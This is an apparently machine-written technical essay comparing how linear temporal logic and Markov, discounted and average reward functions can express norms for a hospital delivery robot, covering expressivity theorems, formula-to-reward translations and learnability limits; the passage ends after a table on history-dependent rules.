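# Expressing human norms in temporal logic and in reward functions: what each can and cannot say

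## What it means for a formalism to express a norm

A norm is a standard that makes some conduct required, forbidden or allowed. Designers of artificial agents have two well-developed ways to give an agent a norm. They can write it as a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and then look for behaviour that makes the formula true. They can also write it as a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, mostly uses rewards. This practice rests on the "reward hypothesis", the claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

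Temporal logic and reward functions both have limits, and a small mathematical literature now maps many of them. The word "express" has different meanings in different theorems, so two correct results can look contradictory. For example, one theorem shows that a suitable reward exists for practically any behaviour a designer might want, while another shows that rewards can capture almost none of the tasks in several large classes.

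### A delivery robot and its norms

Take a robot that carries medicines and linen around a hospital, under these norms:

- Never enter the isolation room.
- Disinfect between wards.
- If you block a corridor, clear it and report it.
- Keep about a metre from patients.
- Keep the chance of a collision on a shift below one in a thousand.
- Keep the fire exit reachable.
- Serve the two wards alike.
- Drive with reasonable care.

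The isolation norm is about as simple as norms get, but the others require more of a formalism. Whether the robot may enter a ward depends on where it was ten minutes ago. "About a metre" is a matter of degree. The collision norm concerns probability, and the fire-exit norm concerns what the robot could still do, whether or not it does it. "Reasonable care" has open texture, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how it applies to unforeseen cases.

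An obligation requires something, a prohibition is an obligation that something not happen, and a permission is the absence of a prohibition. Deontic logic represents these as $O\,p$, $O\,\neg p$ and $\neg O\,\neg p$. A strong permission is instead an explicit exception. For example, the hospital might forbid the isolation room but allow it during a fire. An agent can violate an obligation or a prohibition but not a permission, so a permission changes which behaviour complies only by limiting another norm.

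Neither ordinary temporal logic nor reward has a symbol for "ought". If the robot enters the isolation room, "The robot never enters the isolation room" becomes false, but "The robot ought never to enter" remains true, which is why the entry counts as a violation. A designer working in either language therefore encodes the norm indirectly, by describing the behaviour that would comply with it or assigning reward to that behaviour. The corridor norm is already hard to encode this way because it contains a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force only after the robot has done something it should not.

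### States, policies and rewards

The standard model of the robot's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the robot, a state might be a position on the floor plan and an action a move to a neighbouring position. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

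A policy $\pi$ gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A deterministic policy always gives a single action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time or the history. Following a policy produces a run, which is a complete sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions. If chance plays any part, one policy can produce many runs.

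A Markov reward $R(s,a)$ depends only on the current transition. The discounted return of a run $\xi$ adds the rewards up, each later one shrunk by a further factor $\gamma$:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery at step 3 and −1 for entering the isolation room at step 10. Its return is $0.9^3 - 0.9^{10}$, about 0.73 − 0.35 = 0.38, which is more than the zero it would have got by staying on its charger. The value $J(\pi)$ of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

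### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring it to a hand-built reward. For an objective such as patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, the reward is hard to read and may not match what the designer meant, while an LTL formula is short and fairly intuitive.

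Formulas start from atomic propositions, which are basic statements such as "in ward A". A labelling function marks each proposition true or false in each state. Connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and temporal operators build larger formulas from these propositions. The following rules define when a formula is true at position $i$ of a run.

- An atomic proposition $p$ holds at $i$ if the labelling function marks it true in $s_i$.
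- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") holds at $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at $i+1$.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") holds at $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some position $j \ge i$ and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ up to, but not including, $j$.
- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") holds at $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at some position from $i$ on, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("always") if it holds at all of them.

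A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. LTLf applies much the same clauses to finite runs, so it suits a shift that ends. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses whole transitions as atomic propositions, so a formula can mention actions as well as places.

Now the disinfection norm, for a robot going from ward A to ward B. Let $a$ and $b$ stand for being in each ward and $d$ for disinfecting. A first attempt is

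$$\mathsf{G}\,(a \rightarrow (\neg b\;\mathsf{U}\;d))$$

Suppose the norm is that whenever the robot is in ward A, it must stay out of ward B until it disinfects. A run that goes through ward A, the corridor, the disinfection station and ward B, then stays at the charger for ever, satisfies the formula for this norm. At position 0, $a$ (the robot is in ward A) is true, so the "until" part must hold there. It does, because $d$ (the robot disinfects) first becomes true at position 2, and $b$ (the robot is in ward B) is false at positions 0 and 1. From position 1 onwards $a$ is false, so the if–then holds automatically. The bracketed part of the formula therefore holds at every position. If the run visits ward B before the station instead, $b$ is true at position 2 but $d$ only becomes true at position 3, so the "until" part fails at position 0 and the run doesn't satisfy the formula.

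If the robot leaves ward A and parks permanently, $d$ never becomes true, so the formula is false of that run, although nobody would say the robot had broken the rule. We can fix this by replacing the bracketed "until" with $(\neg b\;\mathsf{U}\;d) \lor \mathsf{G}\neg b$. Adding a corresponding clause for trips from B to A gives a compliance specification, which is a formula true of exactly those runs in which the robot never violates the norm.

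### Sorting runs, and making one policy optimal

A formalism can express a norm by sorting runs into compliant and violating ones. LTL does this directly, and the isolation norm is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg \mathit{isolation}$. Reward can sometimes do the same. If the robot loses 1 at every entry and gets 0 otherwise, compliant runs have return 0 and all others have a negative return. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a richer version, in which the designer partially orders runs of a fixed length and the returns have to match that order. Such an ordering could capture "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty". Some norms can't be expressed by judging runs individually, such as a requirement that the chance of a collision be below one in a thousand, because no single shift shows whether it was met.

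Reinforcement learning researchers more often ask about policies, so perhaps a reward expresses a norm if some compliant policy is optimal under it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows in an appendix that, under this definition, whether a reward can express the norm is a trivial question whenever the desired policy is deterministic and stationary. The reward can simply give 0 when the agent takes the action the policy would take in that state, and −1 otherwise. The desired policy then receives a return of 0, the highest available, and any policy that departs from it in a state it reaches receives less.

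The theorem helps the hospital very little, because to write the reward down, the designer must already know what the robot should do in every state, and the reward just copies that answer. The theorem also depends on its two conditions. A policy that follows the disinfection norm must take the past into account, unless the state already records it. If treating two wards alike means tossing a fair coin between them, no Markov reward makes the coin toss the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

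### Picking out the acceptable policies

Most norms allow more than one policy, and a designer may want a reward that separates all the acceptable ones from the rest. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal if and only if the set consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. The isolation norm meets this condition if the robot's moves are reliable, since the allowed actions are the moves that do not lead into the room.

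A reward function may be unable to express a rule that links choices in different states. Suppose the robot shuttles forever between a north and a south corridor and can keep left or right in each. The hospital accepts either side, provided it is the same in both corridors. (Abel and colleagues use "always move the same direction" in a grid world.) Let $n$ be the total discounted gain, relative to the left-left policy, from keeping right only in the north corridor, and $s$ the gain from keeping right only in the south. Then left-left is worth 0 and right-right is worth $n+s$, while the two mixed policies are worth $n$ and $s$. The values of the two acceptable policies add up to $n+s$, as do those of the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies worth more than both unacceptable ones.

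In LTL the same rule is easy: $(\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{left}) \lor (\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{right})$.

Even within this sense, whether a reward can express a norm may depend on the exact definition. Abel and colleagues have a strict version, in which all acceptable policies must tie for the optimum, and a looser one, in which each must only beat every unacceptable policy. "Keep right in at least one corridor" can be expressed in the looser version, with a reward of 1 for keeping right. It can't be in the strict version, because tying the three acceptable policies forces $n$ and $s$ to zero, and then left-left ties with them too. Abel and colleagues also treat two policies as different when they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can give such a pair different starting values, so it is an easy counterexample, but it reveals little about norms. Cases like the corridor example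 matter more, and they do not seem to be rare. When Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, nearly every setting included sets that no Markov reward could realise. The share that rewards could realise fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Rewards can express the corridor rule after two changes to the set-up. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses several rewards instead of one and calls a policy acceptable if its expected return on each meets a threshold, whether or not the policy is optimal. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in the north corridor, a reward of +1 for keeping right in the north and −1 for keeping right in the south gives left-left a return of 0, right-right about 0.5, and the mixed policies about 5.3 and −4.7. Only the two acceptable policies have returns between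 −1 and 1, and one threshold on this reward and another on its negative enforce that range. Miura proves that such thresholds can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same expected discounted visits to states and actions as an unacceptable one.

The other change is to the state. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the limits found by Abel and colleagues concern rewards that are Markov in the same state space. If the state records which side the robot last used, the designer can subtract 1 from the reward for every change of side.

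### Ranking all policies

Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter standard. They define a task as a policy ordering, which ranks all policies from better to worse, and a reward expresses the task only if its values rank the policies in the same way. Subramani and colleagues use policy orderings to compare formalisms. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering that the other can. For LTL, they rank policies by the probability that a run satisfies the formula. By this measure, LTL and Markov rewards can each produce orderings that the other cannot.

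The main argument for rankings is practical. Training rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment, so what matters is how the reward orders the imperfect policies that training does find. Under the 0/−1 reward with $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that makes a harmless detour on each of its first ten steps loses about 6.5, while one that cuts through the isolation room at step 5 and otherwise copies the target policy loses about 0.6. The compliant policy is optimal, but the reward ranks the robot that enters the isolation room well above the one that makes detours. Abel and colleagues similarly object to the older view that two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. In a grid with a goal and a fire, specifying only the best policy does not distinguish walking into the fire from standing at the start forever.

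There is still a good case for requiring less than a complete ranking of policies. The isolation norm separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, but it does not settle whether two brief trespasses are worse than one long one, or which of two compliant routes is better. A formalism's failure to produce some complete ranking may therefore not matter to the hospital. Subramani and colleagues defend rankings as the most fine-grained measure they know of, since a ranking contains all the information in a set of acceptable policies and more. They are right about that, but such a fine-grained measure will also register differences that are irrelevant to any norm. And where the model is small enough for exact planning, the robot can follow the optimal policy, so the ranking of second-best policies mostly does not matter. Abel and colleagues allow a middle course, a partial order in which the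 designer ranks some policies and stays indifferent about the rest. This seems closest to what is needed for a robot that learns its behaviour. The order would place acceptable policies above unacceptable ones, and grave violations below trivial ones, at least among the policies that training might produce.

Whether a formalism can express a norm also depends on whether the designer knows the building in advance. Subramani and colleagues let the designer choose a new objective for each environment, which makes norms easier to express, but a hospital group would like one statement of the norm for all its sites. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any single reward function being suitable in all of them. An LTL formula over labels such as "isolation room" can be reused with a new floor plan if someone labels the new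 rooms.

### Expressing an objective and learning it

In practice, reward both defines a task and supplies the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it efficiently. Abel and colleagues study only how reward defines a task, and results about expressiveness generally don't cover learning efficiency.

A formalism can express a norm that an agent cannot reliably learn to follow. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. Roughly, PAC-learnable means that in any environment the agent will very probably reach a near-optimal policy after a reasonable amount of experience. The robot's simplest norm, $\mathsf{G}\,\neg \mathit{isolation}$, is not finitary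 because it covers an endless run, and no amount of trouble-free experience rules out a rare transition that leads into the room much later. Limiting the norm to the first 5,000 steps makes it finitary.

Practical methods get around the obstacle by optimising a different objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews a line of work, beginning with Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, that converts a formula into an automaton that gives rewards. Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the original translation in 2019 and proposed a corrected one. These methods add numerical settings, and the best policy for the automaton is guaranteed to be best for the formula only in a limit of those settings that no training run can reach. So an engineer who trains the robot on such an "LTL objective" is training it on a substitute for the formula. Moving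 to a more expressive formalism may not help, because Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy is tractable to optimise in general, though they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to later work.

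## Why temporal logic and discounted reward cannot reproduce each other

Subramani and colleagues give the fullest account of what LTL and reward can each express. They compare 17 formalisms for giving an agent an objective and settle whether each is at least as expressive as each of the others.

Two formalisms besides LTL and Markov reward matter most here. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and pays out rewards according to its own state, so its rewards can depend on the past. Average reward drops the discount and scores a policy by its long-run mean reward per step:

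$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

LTL, discounted reward machines and average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot, so a designer cannot simply choose the most expressive of the three.

The comparison assumes finite environments and stationary policies, which may be randomised. Stationarity is an awkward assumption for norms, because a robot that has to disinfect between wards needs some memory and a stationary policy has none. Some of the possibility results fail without this assumption, but the impossibility results still hold, because a formalism that cannot put the stationary policies in the right order cannot do so for a larger set that contains them.

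In the comparison, "can express" also sometimes means only that a formalism can express something in theory. One of the 17 formalisms applies an arbitrary function to the discounted return of each run, and Subramani and colleagues prove that it can express anything that depends on an expected score for whole runs. With $n$ possible transitions, they give each transition a different whole-number reward and set the discount below $1/n$. No two runs then have the same return, so the function can recover the entire run from its return. With 1,000 transitions, a change at step 10 alters the return by less than $10^{-27}$. They concede that no real computer could use this construction. The impossibility results are therefore more informative for a designer.

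### Three places to wait

Suppose the robot has finished its work and can wait forever at the charger, in a corridor or in the doorway of a ward. The hospital prefers the charger to the corridor and the corridor to the doorway. The environment is deterministic, and each of three deterministic policies picks a different one of these places.

In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces exactly one run. An LTL formula is either true or false of that run, so the policy's satisfaction probability is 1 or 0. To rank the charger above the corridor, the formula must be false of the corridor run, but to rank the corridor above the doorway, it must be true of that run. No formula can be both true and false of the same run, so LTL cannot strictly rank three such policies. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 per step rank all three, with returns of 10, 0 and −10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

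When outcomes depend on chance, policies can satisfy a formula with probabilities between 0 and 1, so one formula can rank many policies. It ranks them by how likely they are to comply, but a norm with degrees, such as keeping about a metre from patients, needs a ranking by how badly they fail. The hospital could write two formulas and rank one above the other, but that ordering is not part of LTL.

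### A small chance of entry

The opposite failure concerns the robot's simplest norm, $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{isolation}$. If the robot enters the isolation room with independent probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and leaves immediately, the probability that it stays out for $n$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, this tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the probability of satisfying the norm on an endless run is 0, whereas at $\varepsilon = 0$ it is 1.

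Now charge the robot 1 for each entry. The expected cost is $\varepsilon$ at every step, so the policy's value is

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\varepsilon = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that enters with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step has an expected discounted reward of −0.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and −0.01 when $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. A robot that enters at every step gets −100. The expected reward approaches 0 continuously as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, with no jump at $\varepsilon = 0$.

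A cleverer discounted reward would not produce the jump either. Suppose no single reward exceeds $c$ in size. The policy with entry probability $\varepsilon$ behaves exactly like the policy that never enters until the first entry happens, and the probability of an entry by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}$. After that, the two can differ by at most $2c$ per step. So their values differ by at most

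$$2c\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}\right) = \frac{2c\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)\right)}$$

For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, this goes to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. The LTL ordering ranks "never enter" first and ties every other policy in the family, including "always enter". If a discounted reward gave all the tied policies the same value $v$, "never enter" would also have value $v$, so the reward could not rank it above them. The argument does not require the rewards to be Markov, so reward machines cannot reproduce the ordering either. Subramani and colleagues prove the result for a slightly different building, where the robot can never leave the forbidden room.

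Which ranking is better depends on the harm the norm is meant to prevent. If every entry exposes patients to infection, the reward ranking suits the norm because it favors a robot that enters once in a thousand steps over one that enters constantly. If the first entry does all the damage, for example by ruining a sterile experiment, later entries don't matter and the LTL ranking is closer to what the hospital wants.

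Even then, an endless run is a problem because every real robot has some chance $\varepsilon$ of straying at each step and so scores 0. Over a shift of 5,000 steps, the probability of staying out is about 0.61 at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 0.007 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so safer robots score higher and the score changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$. Discounting penalizes later entries less, although the norm applies equally strictly throughout the shift. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for an entry at step 500 is less than 0.007.

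The two rankings agree in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 if the first entry gives a reward of −1 and ends the run. The value is then $-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is about −0.09 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and −0.91 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value approaches −1 for every positive $\varepsilon$. With no discount, the value is exactly minus the probability of ever entering, so it jumps from 0 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to −1 for every positive $\varepsilon$.

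### Keeping to one side

Markov reward also cannot express the rule "keep to one side everywhere, left or right", which LTL states in one formula. The two-corridor example showed this failure, which is not caused by discounting.

The failure gets worse as the building gets larger. Suppose the robot patrols $k$ corridors in a fixed order, and some Markov reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal. Left and right must then both be on the list of allowed actions in every corridor, so by Skalse and Abate's result all $2^k$ combinations are optimal. With ten corridors, 1,022 of the 1,024 optimal policies break the rule.

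This explains the negative results of Abel and colleagues. They define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies and as an ordering of runs. For each definition, they find a task that no Markov reward captures. The corridor rule is an example of all three, because the sums that rule out a Markov reward for it apply to the returns of single runs as well as to the values of policies. The rule depends on whether two choices match, and a sum of separate contributions has no term for that.

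Subramani and colleagues adapt Abel's example by swapping the actions in one state, so that the acceptable policies are those that alternate. They show that a popular variant of reinforcement learning, which adds a term for how much the policy randomises, fails in the same way because it adds that term state by state too. A reward machine can express the task because it records the last action.

Applying a function to the expected return, such as the absolute value, can also separate consistent policies from inconsistent ones. Suppose the robot starts in either of two corridors with equal probability and receives 1 per step for keeping left and −1 per step for keeping right. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the policies that keep to the same side in both corridors have expected returns of 10 and −10, while those that keep left in one and right in the other have an expected return of 0. The absolute value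 is therefore 10 for the consistent policies and 0 for the inconsistent ones.

LTL can express the requirement that a robot keep to the same side in every corridor, but it does not distinguish small violations from large ones. A robot that keeps left in nine corridors and right in the tenth violates the formula, just as one that changes sides at every corner does.

### Differences that average reward misses

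Replacing discounted reward with average reward fixes the problem with the isolation norm in one kind of building, where the robot can never leave the isolation room once inside. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends outside the room, its average reward is 1 when it never enters. With any fixed positive chance of entering at each step, it eventually enters and stays there, so its average reward is 0. The probability of satisfying the LTL norm jumps from 1 to 0 in the same way.

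Suppose a robot can reach its charger through a clean corridor or by cutting through an isolation room, and then stays at the charger forever. The two policies differ for only a couple of steps. Average reward divides any finite penalty for the shortcut by the number of steps $N$, so the penalty's effect shrinks to zero as $N$ grows and both policies have the same average reward. Subramani and colleagues use two such paths to prove that average reward cannot rank policies by differences that occur only early in a run. A discounted Markov reward can distinguish these two policies, and so can the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{isolation}$, which forbids ever entering the isolation room.

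The table collects the four test cases. "Average reward" here means a reward for single transitions, without a machine's memory.

| Ordering to express | LTL | Discounted Markov reward | Discounted reward machine | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order of three deterministic policies in a deterministic building | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Never enter" on top, every positive chance of entry tied below | yes | no | no | yes, if the robot cannot leave the room |
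| Both one-sided policies above both mixed ones | yes | no | yes | no |
| Two policies that differ only early in the run | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Translating a formula into a discounted reward

Most engineers who start from a formula want a reward whose best policies are also best for the formula, so that they can run a standard learning algorithm. They do not need the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call such a translation from formula to reward optimality-preserving. The translation algorithm receives the formula and the environment's states, actions and labels, but not the transition probabilities, which are not known in advance in reinforcement learning. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward must maximise the probability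 of satisfying the formula.

They prove that no such translation into discounted reward exists even for "eventually reach the goal", and the proof adapts easily to "never enter the forbidden states". The theorem covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so adding memory does not help.

Suppose the robot must make a delivery to the laboratory. It can take a lift, which arrives in one step but has a 10% chance of trapping it for good, or wait at a locked door that somebody opens with probability 0.001 at each step. The door route succeeds with probability 1 and the lift with probability 0.9, so the formula $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{lab}$ favours the door. With a reward of 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the lift is worth 0.9 and the door only about 0.09, because the robot usually waits a long time for the door to open. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 increases the door's value to about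 0.91, and the robot now chooses the door. But in another hospital, where the door opens with probability 0.0001 at each step, the same reward and discount give the door a value of about 0.5, so the robot takes the lift.

No choice of reward avoids this problem. In a building where the lift always works and the door never opens, the lift must have a strictly higher discounted value than the door. Otherwise the robot could wait for ever at the door and still count as optimal. If the lift instead fails very rarely and the door opens very rarely, the door becomes the better choice under the formula. But discounted values change only slightly when the probabilities do, so the lift still has the higher value.

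Alur and colleagues also review methods that come with a guarantee. One uses a large enough discount factor, and another uses a numerical setting that works similarly. For each hospital, there is a finite value beyond which the best policy for the reward is also best for the formula. That value depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the engineer cannot tell what it is, and only the limit is right for every hospital. This qualifies the "unreachable limit" described in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, since a finite setting is enough for any one hospital.

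### Translating a formula into an average reward

Average reward can easily express the isolation norm if a machine with memory assigns the rewards. The machine gives 1 at every step until the first entry and 0 afterwards. A run with no entry averages 1 and any other run averages 0, so a policy's average reward equals the probability that it satisfies the formula. This reproduces the whole LTL ranking, including the differences between early shortcuts that a reward without memory missed. For "eventually reach the goal", the machine gives 0 until the run reaches the goal and 1 afterwards.

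The difficulty starts with norms that require something again and again, such as "disinfect infinitely often", $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{disinfect}$. Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine that reads only labels can reproduce this formula in every environment. The obvious machine gives a reward of 1 for each disinfection. Suppose one policy always disinfects every thousandth step, so it averages 0.001. Another tries a shortcut that works with probability 0.9, after which it disinfects at every step, and otherwise leaves it stuck forever, unable to disinfect. It averages 0.9. The first policy is better under LTL because it is certain to comply, but the second earns more reward because it disinfects more often on average. More elaborate machines also fail in some environment, because they have finitely many states and the gaps between disinfections can be arbitrarily long.

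They left open whether a machine built for a particular environment, one that reads the actual states and actions, could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that it can for all LTL formulas and for the somewhat larger class of ω-regular objectives, which are the sets of endless runs that a finite automaton can recognise. The translation still does not require the transition probabilities.

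The result requires a reward with memory. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit it drives laps elsewhere for ever, so its average reward depends only on those laps. A car that never visits the station can drive the same laps and get the same average. So under a reward without memory, if the correct policy is optimal, a policy that is certain to fail is optimal too, even when the designer knows every transition probability. A machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

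The general construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are.

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the run and keeps track of what the formula still requires.
2. Pair each state of the environment with each state of the automaton. A pair might be "in the corridor, disinfection still due".
3. Find the accepting end components. These are sets of pairs in which the agent can stay for ever, moving between any two of them, and where a run that keeps visiting all of them satisfies the formula. With probability 1, a compliant run ends up inside such a set and never leaves.
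4. Within them, pick out smaller accepting components with exactly one permitted action in each pair, and give the full average reward of 1 only to runs that eventually commit to one.

The last step, fixing one action per pair, turns the accepting component into a definite routine that includes the disinfection station. The robot is then rewarded for keeping to the routine, whether the routine visits the station every third step or every thousandth, so the construction avoids counting disinfections. If the machine instead gave 1 for any step inside the component, it would reward a robot for pacing the corridor next to the station without ever going in, since the corridor belongs to the component too. Le and colleagues then remove the assumption that the designer knows which transitions are possible.

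The theorem guarantees only that the optimal policies are correct, so the reward may still rank imperfect policies badly. The reward machine is also specific to one floor plan, so a hospital group would keep the formula and generate a new reward for each site.

### Why a correct translation still cannot promise fast learning

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, by Yang, Littman and Carbin, proves that only finitary LTL formulas are PAC-learnable. The theorem holds whatever reward the algorithm uses.

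Their example has two possible worlds. In the first, one action leads to the goal with probability $p$ at each try, and another leads to a trap with the same probability. In the second, the actions are swapped. The agent can't tell the worlds apart until one of these transitions happens, and the chance of seeing one within $N$ interactions is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. With a million interactions and $p = 10^{-8}$, that is about 1%, so the agent has to guess about 99% of the time. More data does not help in general, because for any $N$, $p$ could be so small that the agent would probably still have to guess. Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower version of the result, for safety formulas such as the isolation norm.

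This does not contradict the translation into average reward, because average reward has no such learning guarantee either. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that approximately solves a series of discounted problems and converges to an optimal policy. They believe theirs is the first convergence proof for average reward that makes no assumption about how the states connect. But an engineer cannot tell from convergence in the limit when the robot will be good enough.

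Discounted reward has finite guarantees, and Alur and colleagues explain why these cannot carry over to temporal logic. With a discounted reward, a plan that is optimal for a slightly wrong model of the building is still nearly optimal in the real building. This is false for the isolation norm. Suppose the robot's model gives no chance of drifting into the room from a certain waiting spot, but the true chance is one in a million per step. Over an endless run, waiting there satisfies the norm with probability 1 in the model and 0 in reality. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of this norm into discounted reward can ensure that a nearly optimal policy for the reward yields a nearly optimal policy for the norm. The result holds even if the translation may rebuild the model, as long as each step of the new model uses at most a bounded number of real steps.

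Engineers still translate formulas into rewards. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) call this a common approach and build on it in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*. Their system derives a reward from a formula, trains a policy and estimates how often the policy satisfies the task. If the rate is too low, the system replaces the formula with a stricter one that implies the original and trains again. Measuring satisfaction separately seems right, because a high reward may not mean that the policy complies.

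### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues ask what preferences must be like for the reward hypothesis to be true. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem about preferences between lotteries. Here a lottery is a probability distribution over a finite set of runs. The theorem needs the following axioms.

- **Completeness and transitivity.** Any two lotteries are comparable, and if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
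- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse than B.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery, and the converse also holds.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a score for each run such that better lotteries have higher expected scores. That score need not be a sum of rewards. To get a Markov reward, a further axiom about time is necessary. Subramani and colleagues list three papers that supply one in slightly different forms: Pitis (2019), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), and Bowling and colleagues. In all three, the score $u$ of a run that starts with transition $t$ and continues as $\xi$ has the form

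$$u(t\,\xi) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(\xi)$$

After the same transition, the scores of two continuations $\xi$ and $\xi'$ differ by $\gamma(t)\,(u(\xi)-u(\xi'))$. An earlier event can therefore weaken a preference between two futures but never reverse it.

The discount here may vary with the transition, which the usual definition of return doesn't allow. Alur and colleagues show that when the discount varies by state and stays below 1, the designer can instead use one constant discount and add a dead-end state, which the agent is more likely to enter from states that should be discounted more heavily.

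The corridor rule violates the axiom about time. In the south corridor, the robot should prefer whichever side it kept to in the north corridor, so changing the earlier event reverses the later preference. Adding the robot's last-used side to the state fixes this because the two situations become different states. Similar additions usually fix this kind of failure.

The isolation norm breaks none of these axioms. Its LTL ranking is given by the expected value of a score that is 1 for clean runs and 0 for others. The scheme that gives a penalty of 1 at the first entry and none afterwards also has the required form, with a discount of 1 before the entry and 0 after it. The norm does conflict with a discount fixed below 1. The jump at $\varepsilon = 0$ does not violate the continuity axiom, because that axiom concerns mixtures of whole runs, while the jump appears when a tiny risk recurs forever.

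Other norms break the older axioms, and adding to the state doesn't fix this. Giving keeping out of the isolation room strict priority over deliveries breaks continuity, because no chance of entry, however small, is then worth a delivery, and continuity requires that some chance is. The collision limit of one in a thousand breaks independence. A shift without a collision is better than one with a collision. Suppose each has a one in 2,000 chance of happening, with a collision-free shift otherwise. The collision risks are then zero and one in 2,000. Both are under the limit, so they are equally good under the norm, but independence requires the first to be better. A rule that the robot should toss a coin between two equally deserving wards also breaks independence, because it ranks the toss above choosing either ward outright. A norm that leaves some pair of options unranked breaks completeness,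 unless the designer treats the pair as tied.

Subramani and colleagues ask whether such cases show that the axioms are too strong or that the objectives are unreasonable, but leave the question open. The answer probably differs from norm to norm. A hospital that sets a collision limit presumably still prefers fewer collisions, and uses a threshold because it is easy to check. In that case, the axiom describes the hospital's preferences better than the norm does. Strict priority is harder to treat as a convenient simplification, because the hospital may have meant to rule out any trade-off.

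## Norms that depend on what happened earlier

The corridor rule could be expressed as a Markov reward once the state recorded the last-used side, and the disinfection norm also needs a state that records the relevant history. Suppose ward A, ward B and the disinfection station all open off one corridor. This example covers only the rule for trips from A to B. In each of the four runs below, the robot starts in the corridor, passes through it between visits and then stays in ward B forever.

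| Places visited, in order | Rule |
|---|---|
| ward A, station, ward B | kept |
| station, ward A, ward B | broken |
| station, ward B | kept |
| ward A, ward B | broken |

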